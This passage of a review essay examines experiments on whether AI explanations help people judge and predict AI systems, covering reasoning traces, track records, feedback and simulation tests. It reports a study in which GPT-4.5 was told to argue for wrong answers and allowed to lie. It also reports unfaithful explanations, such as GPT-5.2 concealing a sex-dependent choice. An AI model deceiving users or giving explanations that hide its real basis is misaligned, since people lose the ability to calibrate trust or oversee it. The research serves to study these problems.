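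*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier work, the advantage over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations.

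That could be because explanations from generative AI are more useful or because they are more persuasive. When a system is better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will improve their results, even if they check none of them. Both meta-analyses also compare experiments that used explanations with different experiments that did not, and the two sets may differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call their 2026 analysis of such factors exploratory and warn against reading it as causal.

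### Explanations and sources from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to real websites, both, or neither.

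The researchers generated the explanations post hoc, by giving ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asking why it was correct. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, which is probably why participants who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

The table gives the rates of agreement. The last two columns show how many of the participants' answers would be right at these rates if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

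| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants right, Theta 50% accurate | Participants right, Theta 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Sources were therefore better for checking. But which format produces the most right answers depends on how accurate the system is. At 50% accuracy, sources alone produce slightly more right answers than sources with an explanation. Above about 57%, adding an explanation produces more, because the answers it persuades people to accept are mostly right. This assumes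 that people would react to each answer the same way if Theta were more reliable, which they might not.

Sources helped even though people seldom opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked on a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general, and most of them still stayed with the wrong answer.

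Some explanations contained evidence that the answer was wrong. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, making Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People still agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and on only three questions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

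### Flaws in reasoning and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, put flaws into explanations to see which ones readers notice. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some people saw sound reasoning, while others saw reasoning with an important step missing, a contradiction, or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

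| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, presumably because nothing on the page draws attention to them. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six current models. The pharmacist knew what a complete explanation should contain, which helped her notice that her system's explanation left out the patient's other medicines. These results suggest that many readers would have missed the omission.

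Whether readers reported an error also depended on the verdict. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the benchmark's label for the situation, and 27% did if it didn't match. When the reasoning contained a contradiction, the figures were 55% and 82%. Readers seem to look harder for mistakes in reasoning when they dislike its conclusion, or to treat a bad conclusion as a mistake in itself.

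Park and colleagues found that users' agreement and trust rose and fell together, but that contradictions and invented details clearly lowered both. These results don't fully support their statement that users often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws" in the reasoning. Unsurprisingly, people who failed to notice a flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

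They also varied whether the reasoning was hedged, with words like "might" and "perhaps", or confident, with words like "definitely" and "obvious". Of the people who read hedged reasoning, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 40.5% of those who read confident reasoning. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include people who read sound reasoning, so the lower rate with confident reasoning may partly reflect fewer false alarms.

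All the participants knew to look for errors because the first question asked about them. Someone reading an explanation during ordinary work has no such prompt and might notice fewer errors.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

The explanations in Kim's experiment came after the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared such explanations with the raw chain-of-thought, which the paper calls a reasoning trace. The researchers gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

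The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one addition, which was the trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after the answer was produced.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
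|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. They describe two-sided explanations as the only kind that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

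The table does not support this claim. Readers who can tell right answers from wrong ones would accept many right answers and few wrong ones, so the difference between the two columns is a reasonable measure of that ability. The difference was practically the same for traces as for two-sided explanations. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers, whereas mere persuasion would have raised both. The claim fits one-sided arguments better, since they did raise both, but even they raised acceptance of right answers more.

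Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group that saw no explanation. But in their figures, readers of summaries also did both, by smaller margins.

With 25 people per group, any of these differences could be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point gap between two-sided explanations and no explanation is a difference of about seven judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about 14 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made four of these judgements. The rise in acceptance of right answers among readers of traces is about as large as its margin of error, so it is suggestive at best. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

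Both formats could still help. A model arguing against a wrong answer may find the actual mistake, whereas a model arguing against a right answer can only speculate. In one of the study's examples, the answer to an integral was correct, and the argument against it listed slips that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A careful reader might notice the difference between an actual error and a possible one.

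A confusing trace also seems to have been a useful warning that the answer was wrong. After each problem, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they said it had, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. One-sided arguments removed much of this warning, since people found 83% of them helpful even though the arguments came from a different model and did not describe how the answer was reached.

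The best format again depends on the system's accuracy. If DeepSeek R1 had been right on 80% of the problems and people had behaved the same way, those who read traces would have judged about 69% of answers correctly, and those who read two-sided explanations about 65%. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right on 80%. Two-sided explanations are more attractive where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does in a pharmacy. Most users of commercial models cannot see traces anyway and get summaries at best.

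### Reliance on later cases

Researchers who study single decisions often try to keep people from learning about the system. Schemmer and colleagues told participants whether they were right on two practice reviews but not on the 16 that counted. Vasconcelos and colleagues also gave feedback only during training, so that people's opinion of the AI would not change during the main task. They spread the AI's mistakes evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions to keep people from noticing a pattern.

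These precautions are sensible for measuring the checking use, but they also remove any weakness that an attentive person could discover and then anticipate in new cases, which the calibrating use requires. If a system's errors follow no pattern, even a perfectly faithful explanation cannot help anyone predict where the next one will be.

The proportion of wrong answers in these experiments can also mislead participants about a system's accuracy. The hotel-review classifier was right on 86% of reviews overall, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that participants saw it fail on half of them. Participants who judged its accuracy from the experiment would have underestimated it. Kim's and Palod's participants also saw systems that were wrong half the time.

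Even when the same person makes many decisions, she usually sees an explanation with each one. If she does better on the last few cases, she may have learned where the system fails, or she may just have become better at checking explanations. To tell which, researchers would have to remove the explanations, or test her on cases where they give no clue about whether the system is right, and see whether she still knows when to rely on it.

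Park's experiment comes closest to measuring an effect on later cases. Park and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust the system "to make similar judgments". Among people who saw a verdict that matched the benchmark, average trust was 4.45 after sound reasoning, 3.72 after reasoning with a missing step and 3.10 after a contradiction. So a flawed explanation made people expect less of the system in future, even when its verdict was right. Because each participant saw only one case, it is unknown whether those who saw a flaw would have relied less on the system's next verdict, or would have been more wary only of the kind of case in which the flaw had appeared.

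## Experiments on repeated use

A pharmacist who uses the same AI system for months gets more evidence about it with every prescription. Experiments on repeated use follow people through a series of decisions to see whether their reliance changes as they gather this kind of evidence. Most vary only the system's accuracy or whether people are told the correct answers. A few also vary the explanations, and only those can show how explanations affect reliance beyond the effect of experience.

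### Learning from a track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from the same advisor five times. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, correct or incorrect, and allowed it to lie.

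The first four conversations gave the model a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, participants answered the question again and then saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the participant's original answer to a question they had been unsure about. It was right in about half of these cases.

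Participants switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. So they learned from its record to some extent.

The 61% figure may not be far from what careful reasoning would produce. Suppose someone expects the model to be right 80% of the time and gives this expectation the weight of ten observed answers. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule, she would still estimate its accuracy at 57% after seeing it fail four times out of four. Participants' low confidence in their own answers to the final question implied about a 60% chance of being right, so someone with both estimates would have little reason to prefer her own answer to the model's. However, participants' ratings suggest that they trusted the model less than she would. Most followed the advice of the model that was always wrong,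 even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the model that was always right.

Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 128 new participants who never saw the correct answers. This time the model's record made no difference. Participants switched to its answer 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

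This was a hard test because participants could not judge the model by how often it agreed with them, a clue that people often have. In every group, the participant had been right about two of her first four answers and wrong about two, and the model agreed with two and disagreed with two. A perfect advisor and a useless one therefore agreed with her equally often, and only the quality of their arguments could have told them apart. The experiment comes close to testing whether people can calibrate their reliance from explanations alone, and these participants could not. But the explanations were meant to persuade them, so the result may not apply to a system that makes unintentional mistakes.

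Feedback also seems to matter when the advice contains no arguments. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received only recommendations from an opaque algorithm, without feedback. In aggregate, they showed no learning over time.

### Separating the argument from the record

A model that argues well can persuade people regardless of its track record. To separate the effects of argument and track record, Jones and colleagues ran a third experiment with 420 undergraduates. About half had conversations as before. The others got only a static hint, a message that gave the advisor's answer without a reason. The researchers also assigned feedback at random and kept only the advisors that were always right or always wrong.

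They also made participants' answers to the final question harder to influence, by choosing the question that each participant had been most confidently right about. The advisor always backed the wrong answer to this question. The table shows how often participants mistakenly followed the advisor.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Followed an advisor that had always been right | Followed an advisor that had always been wrong |
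|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Conversations were much more persuasive than hints. When participants received feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of following the advisor by about 8 in conversation and about 5 with hints, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues interpret this to mean that people learned how far to trust the advisor's answers, and that the arguments made every answer more convincing without helping people judge the advisor. On a secondary measure, the change in participants' confidence, a good record did have a larger effect in conversation than with hints, but that result was barely significant. The arguments may therefore have helped people calibrate their trust a little or not at all.

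Without feedback, a bad record didn't reduce reliance in either format. In conversation, the bad advisor persuaded 48% of people and the good one 38%, but with only about 50 people in each group, this difference doesn't show that people preferred the bad advisor.

Feedback also made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the good advisor was wrong. Among those who talked to this advisor, 67% of people with feedback did so, compared with 38% of those without. The people with feedback had just seen it get four questions right, so they had reason to trust it. These advisors had no weak areas, so people could not use a good record to predict which answer would be wrong.

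### Catching errors without drawing a lesson

Participants who got no feedback could still resist some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. Yet by the fifth conversation, those who had heard only false claims trusted the model no less than those who had heard only true ones.

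Participants rejected one piece of bad advice after another without losing trust in the model, so they were checking its outputs but not calibrating their trust. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. They might need someone else to confirm the error before they trust the model less.

The evidence that explanations work as checks on current outputs is weaker than the evidence that they guide future reliance. Jones and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and across the first four conversations the models that told the truth also had good records. The cleanest comparison uses only the first conversation, before the model had any record. In that conversation, true claims did better than false ones in the first two experiments combined (84% against 57%), but barely better in the third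 (65% against 59%).

In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the model had said something incorrect. They gave the model that was always right a 3.0 and the one that was always wrong a 4.0. They may have vaguely sensed that something was wrong, but this did not change whose answer they chose.

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisors, who were other participants and also had to argue for an answer the researchers had assigned. Everyone got feedback. On the final question, people followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

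A perfect record improved the model's ratings for reliability but not the human advisors', even though participants estimated that the always-right humans and the always-right model had made errors about equally often. The model got 5.4 out of 7 if it had always been right and 4.3 if it had been right half the time. The humans may have benefited less because they gave poor reasons even for right answers. One explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". If poor reasons were the cause, explanations affect how much credit people give an advisor for being right. The experiment can't confirm this, because the humans and the model differed in many other ways. For instance, the model wrote messages about four times as long, and 94% of the people who talked to it could tell that it was an AI.

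GPT-5 already won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before participants knew anything about it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained". Feedback about failures is therefore especially important, because people who never learn of a failure have little reason to rely on the system less.

### Carry-over between tasks

Each advisor in those experiments was equally accurate on every kind of task, unlike most real systems. In their experiment on delegation, Biswas and colleagues used a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. The 240 participants updated their beliefs about half as far as the Beta–Bernoulli rule prescribes.

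Participants did ten trials of each task, in random order. On each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. They saw no explanations, so whatever they learned came from this feedback. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer on the next trial.

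Those estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. A participant who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI than another participant started the next about 3 points more confident, or 4 in a simpler analysis, even though the AI's accuracy on the next task was the same for both.

Temperament could explain part of this, since an optimist will give high estimates on every task. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the first estimate on the next one, as long as the analysis left out the participant's final belief about the previous task. Biswas and colleagues randomised the task order, so temperament can't explain this second pattern, and experience with one task must have affected expectations of another.

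Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. A system that makes elementary grammar mistakes may well be worse at other tasks too, so someone who knows nothing else about it could reasonably lower her expectations a little. The carry-over was misleading here because the researchers had fixed the system's accuracy on each task separately, and participants did not know this.

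Even so, it works against what Lee and See call functional specificity. A long run of good advice about doses would raise the pharmacist's trust in the system's advice about interactions, which is much worse. Her task is also harder than the participants'. They did each task in a separate, named block, while her interaction cases arrive mixed in with everything else.

### Beliefs that do not move

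In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues examined individual changes in belief in the same data, which covered 7,200 trials. Participants reported exactly the same belief as before after 67.3% of trials, and the change was smaller than 5 points after 76.4%.

The finding that people update about half as far as they should averages over reports that changed and reports that did not. Most did not change. Those that did moved about 95% as far, on average, as the Beta–Bernoulli rule prescribes. A report was more likely to change when the outcome was surprising, for example when the AI failed after the participant had expected it to succeed.

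Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people ignore most feedback, or that they learn almost perfectly when they pay attention. Participants report their beliefs on a slider, and they may not bother to move it for a small change of mind. Suppose a participant's belief rises by 2 points on each trial, and she moves the slider only once the total reaches 10. She will report no change four times and then a jump of 10 points. The flat reports look like a failure to learn and the jump looks like an overreaction, although she was learning steadily. The figure of 95% is also not a rate of learning, because it leaves out every trial on which the slider did not move.

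One comparison does suggest that some of the flat reports were a real problem. Some participants never moved the slider in all 30 trials. At the start of a task, their estimates were off by 29.5 points on average, almost the same as everyone else's 30.5. By the end, everyone else's error had fallen to 21.1 points, while theirs was still 29.5. Their feedback was just as surprising as the others'. They may have changed their minds without reporting it, but the reanalysis did not model whether their choices about when to rely on the AI reflected such a change.

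The Beta–Bernoulli rule also gives every error the same weight, whereas people apparently give some errors more weight than others. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people how confident an AI was in its answers and had them bet on whether the answers were correct. A few confident errors were enough to damage trust, which then recovered very slowly. By contrast, in *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation based on experiments and on interviews with professionals, Patricia Kahr found that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it. She also found that early experiences could leave people relying on the AI too much or too little for a time.

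### Early experiments that varied explanations

None of the evidence on carry-over or unmoved beliefs involves explanations. But the idea that an explanation could change how people respond to a system's errors is much older than language models. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

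The explanation in that experiment was about the aid in general, so it should have been well suited to calibrating users' reliance. Instead, overall reliance rose. Explaining an aid's weakness can evidently lead users to excuse it.

Kahr's earlier paper, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), compared human-like explanations with abstract ones. Participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI that was either accurate or inaccurate. They trusted the accurate AI more, and their trust in it grew over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations did not raise trust in general, but they raised trust in the accurate AI.

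*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) also examined reliance, and the results were comparable when the study was repeated. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was accurate. This is encouraging because it widens the gap between how much people rely on a good system and how much they rely on a bad one, which Lee and See call resolution. But every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. Kahr's team also found that trust and reliance in earlier cases each predicted both trust and reliance in later ones. An explanation that changes reliance early on could therefore affect later cases too.

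### Reasoning that lacks a decisive fact

Seeing a language model's reasoning might help people remember what information the model lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined who should be hired.

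In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only education and experience. In the next 20 rounds, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. In every round, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

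One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw short reasoning for it, and a third saw longer reasoning that reached the same recommendation in three different ways. The table shows how often participants' final decisions agreed with the AI, and how much their accuracy improved once they could see personality fit.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement in first 20 rounds | Agreement in next 20 rounds | Fall in agreement (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
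|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 8.7 | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 9.0 | 15.0 |

All three groups relied on the AI less when they knew it lacked a decisive fact. The groups that saw its reasoning reduced their agreement with the AI less and gained less from their own knowledge. The length of the reasoning made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and so neglect what only they knew.

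The effect is small, and probably smaller than the gains in accuracy suggest. According to Chen and colleagues, reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when agreeing with the AI was usually a good idea. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started higher and had less room to improve. Agreement with the AI in the last 20 rounds is a more direct measure, and it was about 4 points higher with reasoning than without.

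This was an unusual test of calibrating because the researchers had told participants about the AI's weakness, so they did not have to discover it from the explanations. They only had to apply that knowledge in later cases, and the AI's reasoning seems to have made this harder. Similarly, even if a notice from the supplier warned the pharmacist that the system ignored other medicines, a few paragraphs of sensible reasoning about dose and age might still make her more inclined to accept its advice on interactions.

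But Chen and colleagues withheld feedback so that participants in different groups would not learn at different rates. With feedback, someone who kept seeing the AI reject candidates who turned out to be good hires might soon have found its reasoning less persuasive. The researchers also never removed the reasoning partway through the experiment, so it is impossible to tell whether it changed people's beliefs about the AI or only made each recommendation harder to resist.

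### Do explanations help people learn from feedback?

Even if explanations mostly persuade people who get no feedback, they might still be useful to people who do. The pharmacist can learn from an outcome that the system was wrong, and an explanation might help her understand why.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback in any condition. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials in which participants never learned whether they were right.

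Berger and colleagues compared people working with AI to either people or AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31). When people had both, the combination seemed to do better (*g* = 0.3), although the plausible range, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

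The evidence for this idea is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 of the 370 results, and studies that give feedback may also differ from the rest in their tasks, their participants or the quality of their AI. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time. But none of the 74 studies assigned some participants to get feedback and others to get none. Berger and colleagues say such experiments are needed.

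*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two runs of an experiment of this kind, with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their estimate after seeing an AI's. Some saw no explanation, some saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates in general, and others saw a LIME chart of the factors that influenced its estimate for that couple. After each couple, half of each group learned whether there had been a second date.

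The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If a person first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60%, the weight is 0.5, because they moved half the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 1 means they adopted the AI's estimate, a weight above 1 means they went past it, and a weight below 0 means they moved away from it.

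Feedback clearly raised the weight of advice in both experiments. Explanations raised it by about half as much, but this effect was not reliable, and they did not make people's estimates more accurate. Explanations were no more useful to people who got feedback than to people who didn't, contrary to what Berger and colleagues' pattern would suggest.

Feedback made final estimates more accurate in one experiment but not detectably so in the other. One reason is that, with feedback, more estimates went past the AI's (21.3%, up from 8.5%) or moved away from it (6.6%, up from 3.2%). People tended to go against the AI after they had followed its advice on one couple and found that their own first guess had been better, but a single outcome is a poor guide to the next couple.

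Ahn and colleagues assigned explanations and feedback at random, so their result deserves more weight than a comparison between different studies. But their experiment gave participants little chance to learn from explanations. Only ten couples counted, and the AI was right about 79% of the time, so a participant could expect to see it fail about twice. That is too few failures to learn what kind of couple the AI misjudges, even with explanations.

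## Tests of whether explanations help predict a system

Researchers can test what an explanation has taught people about a system by asking them to predict what the system will do next. This is called a simulation test, because participants have to simulate the system in their heads. It is a more direct measure than whether people follow the system's advice, since they may follow it because they expect the system to be right or only because they find the argument in front of them persuasive.

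In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and the system's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. Suppose the system advises the pharmacist to dispense ibuprofen, giving the dose and the patient's age and healthy kidneys as its reasons. In a forward test, she would see another patient's prescription and predict the system's advice. In a counterfactual test, she would predict the advice if the same patient had kidney disease, or if he had stopped taking warfarin. From the explanation, she could infer that kidney disease might change the advice and that warfarin makes no difference.

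These tests come closer to measuring the calibrating use of explanations than measures of agreement with advice do. The participant doesn't see the system's answer to the case she is predicting, so no argument for that answer can sway her. She has to apply what she learned from a case she has already seen.

### Forward simulation with people

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed versions of both tests in 2017. In their forward test, participants predict an output after seeing an explanation of it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that the explanation can reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for example, comes with the model's predicted probability.

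They therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones explained, and measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. They also balanced the test cases between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong. Otherwise, participants could have done well by working out the true answer and assuming the model would give it.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs on those new inputs again. They couldn't look at the explanations while predicting, so they had to rely on what they had learned. Most experiments on reliance don't include such a test.

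The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted the outputs of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted the outputs of a model that estimated from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, they correctly predicted 63% of outputs for the reviews and 71% for the incomes.

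Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits from only two. LIME raised students' accuracy in predicting the model's outputs on income data by 11 points. Explanations that compared the input with a typical case raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 10 points. Even these results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could also have missed smaller benefits. Students' ratings of the explanations did not seem to predict which ones would help them.

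### Generality and precision

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. In their example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, however good it is as an account of eagles.

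They score explanations on two measures. Both use only the follow-up questions to which a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation:

- **Precision** is the share of these questions on which the model gives the answer that the reader inferred.
- **Generality** is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles have strong wings", because it supports predictions about a wider range of questions.

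The two measures were practically uncorrelated, so an explanation that covers many cases is no more likely to be right about them.

On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) would be hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, but it answered "no" when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there.

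Chain-of-thought was no more precise than post-hoc explanation. For GPT-4, chain-of-thought and post-hoc precision were 81% and 84% on the factual questions, and 93% and 92% on a task of choosing the better of two responses. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.01), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other (0.39). Readers therefore can't use how convincing an explanation is to judge whether it will help them predict a model.

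A precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because a reader might have predicted many of the same answers without the explanation. Chen and colleagues showed that the content of an explanation matters. When they made a model defend an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that a bad explanation can mislead, but not how much a normal one improves predictions.

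### How much explanations add

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what explanations add by comparing predictions with and without them. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
2. The researchers choose another real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
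3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer to it and the new case. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers score the predictions.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The researchers used five smaller or cheaper models as predictors and averaged their results.

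The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30. The explanations reduced the predictor's errors from 20 to 14 in every 100 cases. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

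Every model's explanations helped predictors predict the model overall, with gains between 11% and 37%, or 4 to 11 points of raw accuracy. The gain averaged 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations had no detectable benefit or made predictions worse. The general conclusion also held when predictors read the model's chain-of-thought instead of the explanation it gave to users.

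Even a perfect explanation could not have produced a gain of 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% gain from the model's explanations.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were slightly better in every family tested. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In the other four families, the difference was 1.7 to 3.0 points.

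Models may have some privileged knowledge of themselves, as the researchers conclude, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model without such knowledge. Any capable model could probably have told the predictors much of what they learned, such as which symptoms point to heart disease. A person who already knows this might gain much less from the explanations than the predictors did.

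Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was highest for very small models and was 6–9% for commercial ones.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a vehicle should do when four men would die if it went straight on and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A reader who believed GPT-5.2's explanation would have expected the vehicle to go straight on in both cases and would have missed that the model's choice depended on sex.

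### People and model judges

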